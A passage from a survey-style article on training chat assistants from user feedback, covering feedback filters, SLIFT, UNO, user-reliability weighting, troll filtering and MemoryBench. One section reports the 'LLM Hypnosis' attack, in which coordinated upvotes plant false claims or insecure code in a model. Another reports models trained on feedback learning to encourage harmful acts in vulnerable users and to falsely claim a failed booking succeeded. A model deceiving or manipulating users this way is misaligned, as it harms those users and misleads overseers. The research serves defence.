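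Both versions then read the same 2,622 reactions, recorded while earlier assistants were working in the simulated shop:

| Reactions that the filter read as positive | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Give-ups and polite complaints | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Everything except praise and acceptance | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Plain acceptances, such as "Ok, that works" | 70% | 59% |

The improvement matters most when an assistant is weak. In this shop, shoppers praise an exactly right purchase 40% of the time and simply accept it 20% of the time. Otherwise they say nothing or move on. When the assistant buys nothing, half of the shoppers give up politely. Suppose the assistant makes 20 correct purchases and buys nothing 80 times. If the filter recognizes all the praise and misreads give-ups at the rates in the table, the second version accepts about 11 good attempts and 6 bad ones, for a lesson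 precision of 63%. The third accepts about 10 good attempts and 0.4 bad ones, for a precision of 96%.

In use, abstaining did more harm than this calculation suggests. The assistants that kept working learned from only 10–13% of their good attempts, partly because many attempts that counted as good were only partly right, and users didn't clearly approve of them. The assistants' skills held up for two weeks and then declined.

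The test also favours the third version. Kongsilp built it after the second misclassified polite give-ups, and the guide for labelling its training data includes an example almost identical to one of them. The test reactions also came from the same simulated shopper. The drop from 15.8% to 1.0% shows that the added question fixed a known fault, but the test does not measure how well the filter would recognize politeness in real customers, who may express it in ways the guide does not cover.

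Even the larger model had trouble with such reactions. Given the difficult examples it had written, it labelled half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as positive. It also labelled 16% of the reactions thanking the assistant for trying as approval. Some of these may have been poor examples, since a model asked to write sarcasm can produce something that looks sincere. But the filter was trained on these labels, so it could learn the larger model's errors too. A developer could have people label the hardest reactions and use the model for the rest.

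### Splitting a message into parts

The feedback sense still gives each message a single score, which works better for a shopper who says only "I said size 9" than for the user with the sales plot. Li and colleagues developed SLIFT, which splits a message before interpreting it. The model being trained does this itself, without help from a stronger model. It first lists each correction, preference or request in the message separately, then compares each one with the original request.

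Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy request x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also satisfy part c of the user's message. The model sorts each part into one of three groups:

- A requirement of the task, if V(x; c) = V(x). Every fully valid answer already has this property.
- An optional refinement, if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. Some valid answers have the property and others do not.
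- Nothing to learn, if the part is unclear, conflicts with the request, asks for something separate or only expresses a feeling.

In practice the model cannot list all valid answers, so it follows written instructions to check whether an answer would be wrong or incomplete without the property. The model is also told not to treat a user's later mention of something as evidence that the task required it.

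Applied to the message about the sales plot, this process classifies December as a requirement, because a plot of monthly sales in 2025 has to include it. Green is an optional refinement, since a valid plot can have bars of any colour. The email is a separate task and the thanks contain no request for a change, so the model has nothing to learn from either. The y-axis label is borderline because a strict model might classify an unlabelled plot as incomplete, but suppose this one treats the label as an optional refinement.

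Requirements and refinements train separate LoRA adapters. The one for requirements, which Li and colleagues call the Generalist, learns to answer as the base model would if given the requirement in advance. This should make the assistant include every month by default.

The other adapter, the Specialist, decides whether to improve an answer the Generalist has written. Given the request and the answer, it outputs either KEEP or APPLY. After APPLY, it adds short instructions, and the Generalist revises its answer once. To create training examples for the Specialist, the base model retains only the user's optional refinements that are justified by the request or the answer itself. Adding a missing axis label is justified, because without it a reader can't tell whether the bars show euros or units sold. The base model should drop the preference for green bars, because nothing in the request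 suggests them. If someone later asks for a plot of rainfall, the Specialist can tell the Generalist to add an axis label if it is missing, and should otherwise output KEEP.

Li and colleagues checked the sorting with another model, Qwen3.7-Max. Of the 500 parts of WildFB messages that SLIFT had labelled as requirements, Qwen gave 84% the same label. It labelled 44 as optional refinements and 22 as containing nothing to learn. If Qwen's labels are correct, about 13% of the parts would change the assistant's default behaviour without good reason. For simulated feedback from MemoryBench, agreement was 92%.

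The same model also judged how useful the users' first reactions were. A reaction counted as fully usable if it concerned the answer, helped diagnose what was wrong, was specific and allowed the assistant to act on it. All four conditions held for 97% of reactions from the simulated users in MemoryBench, but for only 50% of those from the real users in WildFB. The difference was almost as large for similar kinds of task, so simulated users are a much easier test for a filter than real ones.

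### What splitting and sorting added

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on two models and removed its parts one at a time. The table shows the results for the larger model, Ministral3-14B. The MemoryBench column gives scores after training on simulated feedback, and the other two give scores after training on real messages from WildFB. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, so its scores do not depend on grading by a model.

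| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Without splitting messages | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Sorting without the original request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Requirements and refinements in one adapter | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Without the Specialist | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist trained only on APPLY | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

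Every part helped on all three tests. Scores fell most when the Specialist was given no examples of good answers to leave unchanged. Its changes then broke instructions that the answers had already followed, and the IFEval score fell well below the base model's. In the full version, the Specialist changed only 13% of the answers on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning on which SLIFT did not improve the score.

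None of these variants puts the discarded parts back into training, so the table can't show how much ignoring them helped. The closest comparison is with three methods that trained on whole messages. After training on WildFB, all three scored slightly below the base model on every test, for both models. That supports sorting the feedback, but two of the methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, also used a learning rate 25 times as high as SLIFT's and made eight passes over the data instead of two. This heavier training may explain part of their drop in scores. The researchers also did not test whether an untrained model could improve its answers just by getting a second attempt, which the Specialist provides.

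### Comparing feedback with what the model expected

A model can sort feedback reliably only if it understands the task. When a user asks for something the model would never have thought of, the request may contain knowledge the model lacks, or it may be a mistake. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. Their method, UNO, measures how surprising the feedback is and uses surprising feedback more cautiously.

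UNO first discards conversations in which the user never replied. The model then draws a set of rules for a better answer from each remaining conversation. For example, if a user complains that a news report about a research paper is too technical and ignores the paper's effect on society, the rules might be to use plain language and to emphasize real-world impact. If the model finds no rules, UNO drops the conversation. Otherwise, the model revises its old answer, and the old and revised answers form a preference pair.

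The method then groups conversations that have similar requests and rules. For each request, the model predicts the rules without seeing the user's feedback. A separate model compares this prediction with the rules from the log and outputs a distance between 0 and 1, called the cognitive gap. UNO averages the gap over each group and compares the average with a fixed threshold.

Wang and colleagues justify this with Bayes' theorem. Let α be the share of feedback that is useful, and let r be how many times more likely useful feedback is than noise to have a small gap. Then

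P(noise | small gap) = (1 − α) / (1 − α + α·r)

If half of all feedback is useful and r is 10, only 9% of the feedback with a small gap is noise. The researchers assume that noise and useful knowledge are about equally likely to produce a very large gap. A gap this large therefore doesn't help distinguish them, and the chance of noise stays at 50%.

When a group's average gap is small, UNO trains an adapter on the preference pairs to improve the model's direct answers to such requests. It keeps the adapter only if a judge, using the users' rules, prefers the adapter's answers often enough on held-out examples. When the gap is large or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic learns to predict the users' rules from a request and a first answer, and the unchanged base model uses these predictions to revise its answer. For a new request, UNO finds the most similar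 group and uses that group's adapter or critic. If no group is similar enough, the base model answers without either.

The argument works best for random noise, which a model is unlikely to predict. If the model has learned the same misconception as many of its users, it will predict their mistaken corrections and the gap will be small. Correct feedback can also produce a large gap, as when a company's employees consistently ask for reports in a house style the model has never seen and couldn't have guessed. UNO would still learn from this feedback through a critic, which is better than discarding it, but each answer then takes longer.

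Averaging over groups also means UNO doesn't score each message separately. The model could easily predict that a plot needs all its months and a labelled axis, but not that it needs green bars. In a large group of plotting requests, this surprising rule would hardly change the average, and the green bars would stay in the preferred answer.

On MemoryBench, UNO improved both tested models in all four groups of tasks, by 0.8 to 6.1 points, though only half of these gains were statistically significant. Training a single adapter with DPO on the same preference pairs lowered the score in five of the eight cases, once by 14 points. UNO's gains therefore depended on how it used the pairs.

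Further tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that much of UNO's gain came from the grouping. With short requests and long answers, the full method scored 77.1 and the base model 74.4. Without grouping, the score fell to 71.0. With grouping but no critics, it was 76.4. The critics mattered more for long requests with short answers, where they added 3 points for one model and 5 for the other. Putting the extracted rules directly into the model's input made answers worse than using no feedback, perhaps because a rule from one conversation often doesn't suit the next.

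These scores can't show whether UNO or SLIFT is better. Both studies used MemoryBench with Qwen3-8B, but on tasks with short requests and long answers, the unchanged model scored 74.4 in one study and 53.7 in the other, so the scores are not on the same scale. The two studies and the benchmark share two authors, Qingyao Ai and Yiqun Liu, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### What each method discards

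The methods differ most in what they do with approval and with personal preferences. The table shows how each would treat these reactions if the user sent them as separate messages:

| Reaction | WildFeedback | Feedback sense, third version | SLIFT | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Makes no pair | Abstains | Has nothing to sort | Discards it |
| Praise for the answer | Marks it as satisfaction | Accepts a lesson | Finds no change to learn | Discards it unless it yields a rule |
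| Thanks after a failed attempt | May mark it as satisfaction | Should abstain | Finds no change to learn | Discards it unless it yields a rule |
| "December is missing" | Adds it to the preferred answer | Asks for a retry | Changes the default behaviour | Turns it into a rule |
| "Make the bars green" | Adds it to the preferred answer | Asks for a retry | Drops it unless the context supports it | Turns it into a rule |

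Politeness is unlikely to mislead SLIFT, because it looks for requested changes and does not treat thanks as approval. For the same reason, it learns little from praise. A message with neither a requirement nor a refinement can serve only as an example in which the Specialist should leave the Generalist's answer unchanged. The feedback sense learns mainly from approval, so it has to distinguish real approval from politeness. A developer could combine the two methods, using SLIFT for detailed complaints and a filter like the feedback sense for short reactions, but neither Li and colleagues nor Kongsilp tested this.

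None of the four methods learns anything from users who leave without replying. They also have trouble when a user makes a specific, confident correction that is false. SLIFT and UNO can compare the correction with the model's existing knowledge, which helps if that knowledge is right. If the assistant answers that a museum closes at six and the user says eight, the museum may have changed its hours since the model was trained, or the user may be thinking of another museum. Reading the message more closely won't show which is true, but the developer may know how often that user has been right before.

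## Deciding which users to trust

Suppose one user says that the museum closes at eight and two others say six. A simple vote would settle on six. But if the first user is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the developer should believe the first. Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982 how much each vote should count, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. A voter who is right with probability p gets the weight

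w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the largest total wins. The first user's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so eight wins by 2.20 to about 0.8. In terms of odds, the first vote multiplies the odds for eight by 9, and each of the other votes divides them by 1.5. If the two times were equally likely beforehand and one of them is correct, the odds are now 4 to 1, so the museum closes at eight with a probability of 80%. It would take six users of the weaker kind to outvote the first.

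A user who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their vote is evidence for the other answer. When all voters are equally accurate, a simple majority is the best rule, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves for combining language models' answers.

The result changes if more than two answers are possible. Two people who are both wrong may then give different answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which also combines language models, uses the weight log(p·m / (1 − p)), where m is the number of wrong answers, all assumed equally likely. If the museum could close at any of five times, m is 4. The first user then has a weight of 3.58 and the other two have 1.79 each, so the vote is exactly tied.

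### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Developers seldom know how accurate a user is, because they seldom know which answers were good. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with medical records, where different observers recorded different things about a patient and nobody knew the truth. Their method estimates the observers' error rates and the true labels together. Applied to thumbs ratings, it works like this:

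1. For each answer, take the share of users who approved it as a first guess of the probability that it is good.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Use them to estimate the share of all answers that are good, and for each user the share t of good answers that the user approves and the share f of bad ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is good, using the users' estimated t and f.
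4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, if two of three users approved an answer, its probability of being good starts at 67%. Step 2 then finds that 70% of all answers are good, and estimates how often each user approves good answers (t) and bad ones (f). The first approver approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the second 60% and 40%, and the user who rejected the answer 90% and 10%. The odds that the answer is good start at 7 to 3. Each approval multiplies them by t/f and each rejection by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which gives 7/3 × 3 × 1.5 × 1/9, or about 1.17. The probability falls to 54% because the user who rejected the answer is the best of the three at telling good answers from bad ones.

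Recording how often each user approves good answers and how often they approve bad ones is better than keeping a single number per user. If someone approves 95% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, their thumbs up is almost uninformative because it multiplies the odds that an answer is good by only 1.06, but their thumbs down halves those odds.

The method assumes that users make their mistakes independently of each other. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption, though one that simplifies reality. If two of three users share a misconception and always agree, the method will rate them as excellent judges and the third, who may be right, as a poor one. The basic method also assumes that a user has the same error rates on every answer. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, sets the probability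 of a correct rating at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the user's ability and β is higher for easier items. A user with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time when β is 1, but only 61% when β is 0.2.

### Why chat feedback is too sparse

Dawid and Skene's method compares people who rated the same items, but in a chat service usually only one person sees each answer. If the assistant is right with probability p, a user who approves right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f will approve p·t + (1 − p)·f of all answers. A user who approves 70% may be a perfect judge of an assistant that is right 70% of the time, or may press thumbs up at random 70% of the time. More ratings from the same user can't distinguish these cases.

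A few ratings give only a rough estimate of a user's accuracy, even when the correct answers are known. If a user was right 9 times out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%, and the corresponding weights run from about 0.4 to 4. A user who was right four times out of four would get an infinite weight. Some alternatives to Dawid and Skene's procedure need even more data, because they count how often groups of three raters give each combination of labels. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) warns that these methods may struggle when labels are scarce.

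Developers can use sparse data more safely by starting from a reasonable guess. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two raters, both language models. It started from 400 human labels and a prior that favoured correct labels, with a strength of 2 for correct and 0.5 for incorrect ones. If a developer added these numbers to each user's record as imaginary ratings, a user with four correct ratings out of four would have an estimated accuracy of 92% instead of 100%, and a new user would start at 80%.

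These applications from 2025 and 2026 avoid the sparsity because a language model can label every item. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so assuming that their errors are independent is no safer for them than for people.

### Ranking the users of a voice assistant

Amazon and Meta tested weighting feedback by user in 2022 and 2023, on systems much simpler than today's assistants. For *Accurate Training of Web-based Question Answering Systems with Feedback from Ranked Users*, Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti (2023) collected 16 million answers, each a sentence from the web, that users of a popular voice assistant had rated as good or bad. They removed users who had rated fewer than four answers and ranked the rest in two ways.

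The first ranking used a classifier trained on existing question-answering data. The classifier scored each answer from −1 (surely wrong) to +1 (surely right), and the researchers multiplied that score by the user's rating of −1 or +1. A user's reliability was the average of these products. Because each rating was compared with the classifier's score, this method could rank users even if nobody else had rated the same answers.

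The second ranking compared users with each other. People seldom ask a question in exactly the same words, so the researchers grouped similar questions into 50,000 clusters, over 95% of which had at least 100 ratings. They then ranked users by how closely their ratings matched each cluster's average.

They then trained a model to choose the right sentence from Wikipedia. It learned first from a large annotated dataset, then from the user feedback, and finally from a small dataset of the same kind as the test data. Experts also checked samples of the ratings. The table shows how well the ratings agreed with the experts' (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and how often the final model ranked a correct sentence first.

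| Feedback used | Agreement with experts | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% |
| All | 0.49 | 86.1% |
| Random tenth | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| Top tenth, ranked by the classifier | 0.73 | 87.0% |
| Top tenth, ranked by other users | 0.53 | 84.6% |

Most of the improvement came from using the feedback at all. Selecting users with the classifier added about one point over using all the feedback or a random tenth of it. Selecting users by their agreement with other users removed nearly all the benefit, even though the ratings from users chosen this way agreed slightly better with the experts' ratings. The researchers suspect that the clusters grouped questions that were not equivalent.

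The one-point gain may not have come from finding better judges. The classifier was a larger version of the model in training, so choosing users who agreed with it may have passed on some of the larger model's knowledge. Training on the classifier's own ratings, without the users, would have tested this. The researchers also warn that the ranking favours easy questions. A user who rates an answer correctly gains only 0.1 if the classifier gave it a score of 0.1, but 0.9 on an easy question where the score was 0.9. Users also lose points when they correct the classifier.

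### When the ratings stay on the device

In federated learning, users' ratings stay on their devices, so a developer can't use them to rank users. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights, which a server averages. *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback* (Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2022) studied how much unreliable users harm this process. Its models sorted news articles into 20 topics and classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative.

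They first trained weak models on 1% of the data and asked paid workers whether the models' labels were right. The workers approved 79% of the correct topic labels but rejected only 55% of the wrong ones. For the reviews, the figures were 76% and 70%. Some workers approved nearly everything, and others rejected nearly everything.

The researchers then simulated 15 devices whose users made mistakes at these rates. The model learned approved labels as correct, and learned from each rejection only that the rejected label was wrong. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.0% on the news articles and from 77.4% to 85.2% on the reviews. Training on the models' own guesses without any feedback gave 60.8% and 77.3%, so the feedback accounted for most of the gain. Perfect feedback would have given 75.1% and 88.6%.

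The gap between the two tasks follows from the formula for lesson precision. About 59% of the weak model's topic labels were correct, and simulated users approved 79% of those and 45% of the wrong ones. So about 72% of the approved labels were correct, compared with about 90% for the reviews. Rejections were also less useful for the news articles, because each one ruled out only one of 20 topics.

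Different kinds of unreliable user did different amounts of damage:

| Users on the 15 devices | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 73.7% | 88.4% |
| Sampled from the paid workers | 65.4% | 85.6% |
| Approve nearly everything | 61.0% | 77.2% |
| Reject nearly everything | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Nearly always wrong | 55.9% | 64.9% |

These models already used a training loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the server could also give more weight to updates from reliable users, but did not test this. The server would need some way to measure reliability without seeing the ratings. A developer could send every device the same few answers of known quality and have it report only how well its user judged them, though many users would ignore the extra questions. The simulated errors were random, while real users probably make more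 mistakes on difficult items.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, intending to train later versions on its conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) noted that this would require learning methods that could withstand users who misbehave on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a developer should look for such "trolls" by judging single messages or whole users.

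Their benchmark used messages that crowdworkers had labelled as safe or unsafe. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user, made half the users trolls and mislabelled the trolls' messages. A classifier had to learn what was unsafe from only 200 messages. To find false labels, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and compared its predictions with the labels in the part left out. One filter removed each message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all of a user's messages if too many disagreed. A third did both. A fourth, softer filter scored each message by combining how well its label agreed with the prediction and how well the labels on the user's other messages agreed on average.

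The table shows the final classifier's error rate for three kinds of troll and for a group without trolls:

| Filter | Flips 80% of labels | Labels carelessly | Marks subtle unsafe messages as safe | No trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% | 21% | 4% |
| Single messages | 19% | 8% | 31% | 5% |
| Whole users | 23% | 13% | 38% | 6% |
| Users, then messages | 12% | 8% | 28% | 5% |
| Softer mixture | 15% | 9% | 30% | 4% |
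| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Judging users helped only when the filter also judged individual messages. Removing all of a user's messages worked worse than removing single messages, because even trolls labelled some messages correctly and the training set was small. For careless users, looking at their other messages didn't help.

All of these filters made things worse when the trolls supplied only subtle unsafe messages and marked them as safe. The training data then contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the checking models learned the trolls' labels. Ju and colleagues consider this case realistic but left it unsolved. Their filters also removed some honest users, which slightly raised the error rate in two of the user-based tests without trolls.

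The researchers also tried the softer filter on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. It was better at finding poor messages than a filter that judged each message alone, but the test covered rude or nonsensical messages, not false ratings.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later applied user filtering to real ratings. They trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs up and down from BlenderBot 3's users to predict whether an answer was good. The model was right 80.7% of the time on answers about which three crowdworkers agreed. Removing users who disagreed too often with the cross-checking models raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 paid crowdworker labels helped much more than filtering, giving 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings to those labels gave 89.2%.

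Their data also show why a developer shouldn't ignore everyone who behaves badly. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of them. Crowdworkers then judged samples of the chatbot's answers:

| Answers that crowdworkers judged good | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
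| User pressed thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| User called the answer off-topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| User called the answer nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

In ordinary conversations, a thumbs up doubled the odds that an answer was good compared with no rating, but in adversarial ones it raised them by only about 30%. Complaints were about equally informative in both. A user who insults the chatbot may still be right that its answer was off-topic, so a developer could discount that user's praise but keep their complaints.

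### Planting content through ratings

Filters that look for frequent mistakes can miss a user who rates honestly on most subjects but falsely on one. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user with no special access could spread a false claim this way. The user asks questions that sometimes lead the model to state the claim, then gives a thumbs up whenever it does. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the claim to other users.

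The researchers mixed such ratings with ordinary preference data and used KTO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, 10% of 2,000 examples promoted a fictional animal. When asked to choose between two statements, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. False financial news was easier to plant, perhaps because the untrained model already chose it 34% of the time. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of false ratings mattered more than their share, so a large service isn't safe just because it has many honest users. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on them would have missed the problem.

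The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly reverted to its earlier knowledge, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, only 16% of answers contained the planted claims. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions when 10% of the training examples promoted it. Hillel and colleagues conclude that ratings can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact. They also describe DPO as similarly vulnerable, but its figures were far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Commercial services may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

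Hillel and colleagues call for defences but did not test any. Since the absolute number of false ratings matters, a developer could limit how many ratings each account can contribute on a subject. With a limit of five, a person would need 20 accounts to plant 100 false ratings. The filter could also reject conversations in which the user dictates an answer and then approves it, or hold back a sudden cluster of similar ratings for a human to check. These measures would make an attack harder, but someone with many accounts and varied wording might still succeed.

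### Users whose approval is easy to win

Sincere users can also distort what a model learns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a small group approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It identified them from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but further tests found the same effect without such an explicit description.

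The average rating would not reveal this problem, and a random audit of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model. A developer would need to audit vulnerable users' conversations separately or exclude their approval from training on sensitive subjects, but both require identifying those users first.

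Williams and colleagues tried two other defences. Adding conversations from safety datasets did not help much, even at 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking failed, but users could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and when a filter was used, it more often learned to talk users out of the trip instead. User weighting couldn't have solved this, because every user lacked the same information.

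Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful answers. The 2% result shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it happens in real services.

### Whose feedback gets discounted

A trust score based on agreement can't distinguish a careless user from one with different needs. Suppose most of a recipe assistant's users want measurements in cups, while a minority want grams. The two groups agree about what makes a good answer in two thirds of cases and want opposite things in the rest. If everyone rates 95% of answers correctly by their own group's standard, a majority user gets a weight of 2.94. A minority user matches the majority's standard only 65% of the time and gets a weight of 0.62. The filter therefore gives a minority user's ratings about a fifth of the weight of a majority user's,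 even on questions where both are equally reliable, such as whether the oven was too hot.

This can reinforce itself. If the assistant learns mainly from the majority, its answers suit the minority less well, and the minority complains more. A filter that compares users' feedback with the assistant's predictions will then rate minority users as even less reliable.

New users have a similar problem. Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti dropped everyone with fewer than four ratings, which is understandable because a score based on three ratings means little. But people who try an assistant once and leave are probably less satisfied than those who stay, and this rule discards their feedback. Giving new users the average weight until they have a longer record would keep their feedback, but it would also make it easier to plant content from fresh accounts. Limiting the number of lessons per account would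 reduce that risk.

Developers can reduce the harm to minority users by scoring only judgments that have a right answer. For example, a user's trust score can depend on whether they correctly notice that a recipe leaves out the eggs, but not on whether they prefer cups or grams, which the assistant should store in its memory for that user. Before using the scores, developers should also compare how often the filter rejects correct feedback from users with different languages, regions and levels of experience. Separate scores for each subject would be fairer still, since a good judge of recipes may know nothing about medicine, but each score would then be based on even fewer ratings. In specialist fields, a user's profession may therefore be more informative than their rating history.

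## Specialist domains, where judging an answer takes expertise

A patient can usually tell whether a medical answer is clear, but not whether it is right. A client reading a legal argument has the same problem, as does a manager who can't read code and asks an assistant for a program. Weighting users by their past ratings doesn't help much if nearly all of them lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

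When Ai and colleagues tested assistants on MemoryBench, scores fluctuated most on legal and academic tasks as the assistants collected more feedback. The users' lack of expertise may not have been the cause, because a language model with access to reference answers or grading criteria played the users.

### How MemoryBench works

The benchmark combines 11 public datasets in English and Chinese and covers three domains. The open domain includes everyday and creative tasks, such as writing stories and answering questions about long conversations or television scripts. In the legal domain, an assistant summarizes cases, answers questions about Chinese law and drafts whole judgments from the facts of a case. In the academic domain, it proposes research ideas, explains science to the public and looks for weaknesses in research papers. The researchers drew up to 250 cases from each dataset and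 kept a fifth of them for testing.

Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the assistant, simulated the users. For most tasks, it received a description of the user, including their level of expertise, and the reference answer or grading criteria. It then replied to the assistant's answer as this user might, for up to three turns. A separate step scored the answer from 1 to 10, and this score determined how likely the user was to press "like", "dislike" or "copy". For questions about long conversations and television scripts, fixed rules turned the result of an automatic check into a score.

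Nine annotators, mostly students, compared the simulated messages with messages that people had written for the same 200 tasks. They were evenly split on which sounded more natural, and preferred the simulated message overall in 59% of comparisons. This shows that the simulated messages read like human ones, but not that real clients would notice the same faults, since few of them would have the reference answer.

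All the assistants used the same model, Qwen3-8B, with unchanged weights. One had no memory. Four simply retrieved whole sessions or single messages, matching them by wording or by meaning. The other three used purpose-built memory systems. A-Mem writes linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts and keeps them up to date, and MemoryOS moves memories between short-term, mid-term and long-term storage. The table shows the assistants' scores on the test cases after storing the training conversations.

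| Assistant | Open | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.2 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Retrieval by wording, single messages | 57.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 |
| Retrieval by wording, whole sessions | 65.0 | 71.1 | 47.8 |
| Retrieval by meaning, single messages | 57.6 | 70.5 | 46.4 |
| Retrieval by meaning, whole sessions | 65.8 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
| A-Mem | 62.4 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | – | 69.7 | 44.5 |
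| MemoryOS | 58.9 | 62.1 | 42.9 |

For each dataset, 0 is the lowest score in the experiment and 100 the highest. The lower numbers in the legal column therefore don't show that law was harder.

In these results, assistants with memory did better than the model alone in only 6 of 20 comparisons, 4 of them in law, although Ai and colleagues write that they mostly did better. Plain retrieval had the best score in every domain. The researchers suggest that the purpose-built systems handle feedback poorly because they were designed to store facts, whereas a feedback log records how well the assistant did. These systems could also be slow. MemoryOS took 15 to 21 seconds to store a case, while plain retrieval took less than 0.6, and Mem0 could not finish storing one set of television scripts.

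### Why the scores fluctuated

In another experiment, the assistants stored the training conversations in batches of 100 and retook the whole test after each batch. Their scores went up and down, especially in the academic and legal domains, whereas steady learning should have made them rise and then level off. Ai and colleagues give as "one possible reason" that feedback in these fields may be harder to interpret without domain knowledge, but they did not test this.

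The simulated users in the experiment needed little legal knowledge because they could find faults by comparing an answer with the reference or the criteria. If a lack of expertise was the problem, the assistant probably lacked the knowledge to make sense of feedback that was mostly accurate.

The researchers also had the model answer questions again, this time given the whole conversation, including the feedback. Its score for legal writing rose from 5.9 to 6.8 out of 10. Academic and creative writing improved more, by 1.3 and 1.4 points, but they had started lower, and all three ended at 6.7 or 6.8. This suggests the model could use legal feedback about as well as other feedback. The evidence is weak, though, because the same model without feedback had scored 7.1 on legal writing in the main experiment, so the two sets of scores don't seem comparable.

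Feedback from memory helped much less. Some of the assistants had stored conversations about the same questions they were tested on, but even the best one beat the model without memory by only 0.4 to 1.0 points in each domain. Memory sometimes made results worse, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant memories in the model's input.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A court was trying one of its own judges, named Wang, for bribery, and the question was whether it had jurisdiction. According to the reference answer, it did not. None of the four assistants shown retrieved a memory that addressed the question. They retrieved conversations about other subjects, including blackmail, arbitration and the procedure for executions. Mem0 retrieved a note about a man named Sun, and its answer digressed to Sun's conduct. Three of the assistants concluded that the court had jurisdiction,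 and the fourth discussed whether the prosecutor could bring charges. Irrelevant memories could also make scores fluctuate, because each new batch changes the search results.

The example also shows a problem with the scoring, because the highest of the four scores went to an answer that reached the wrong conclusion. Three of the five legal datasets use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. The best legal assistant in the table, which retrieved single messages by wording, improved on all three. But it did worse than the model without memory on legal writing and on nine of the ten measures for drafted judgments. It may have picked up legal phrasing from the stored conversations without getting better at law.

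### How much could be chance

Some of the differences could also come from small test sets. In the dataset LimitGen-Syn, an assistant has to find a weakness in a research paper. The researchers sampled 250 papers and kept 50 for testing. The model without memory named the right kind of weakness in 46% of them. Each paper counts as 0 or 1, and the standard deviation was 0.498, so the standard error of the average is

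0.498 / √50 ≈ 0.07

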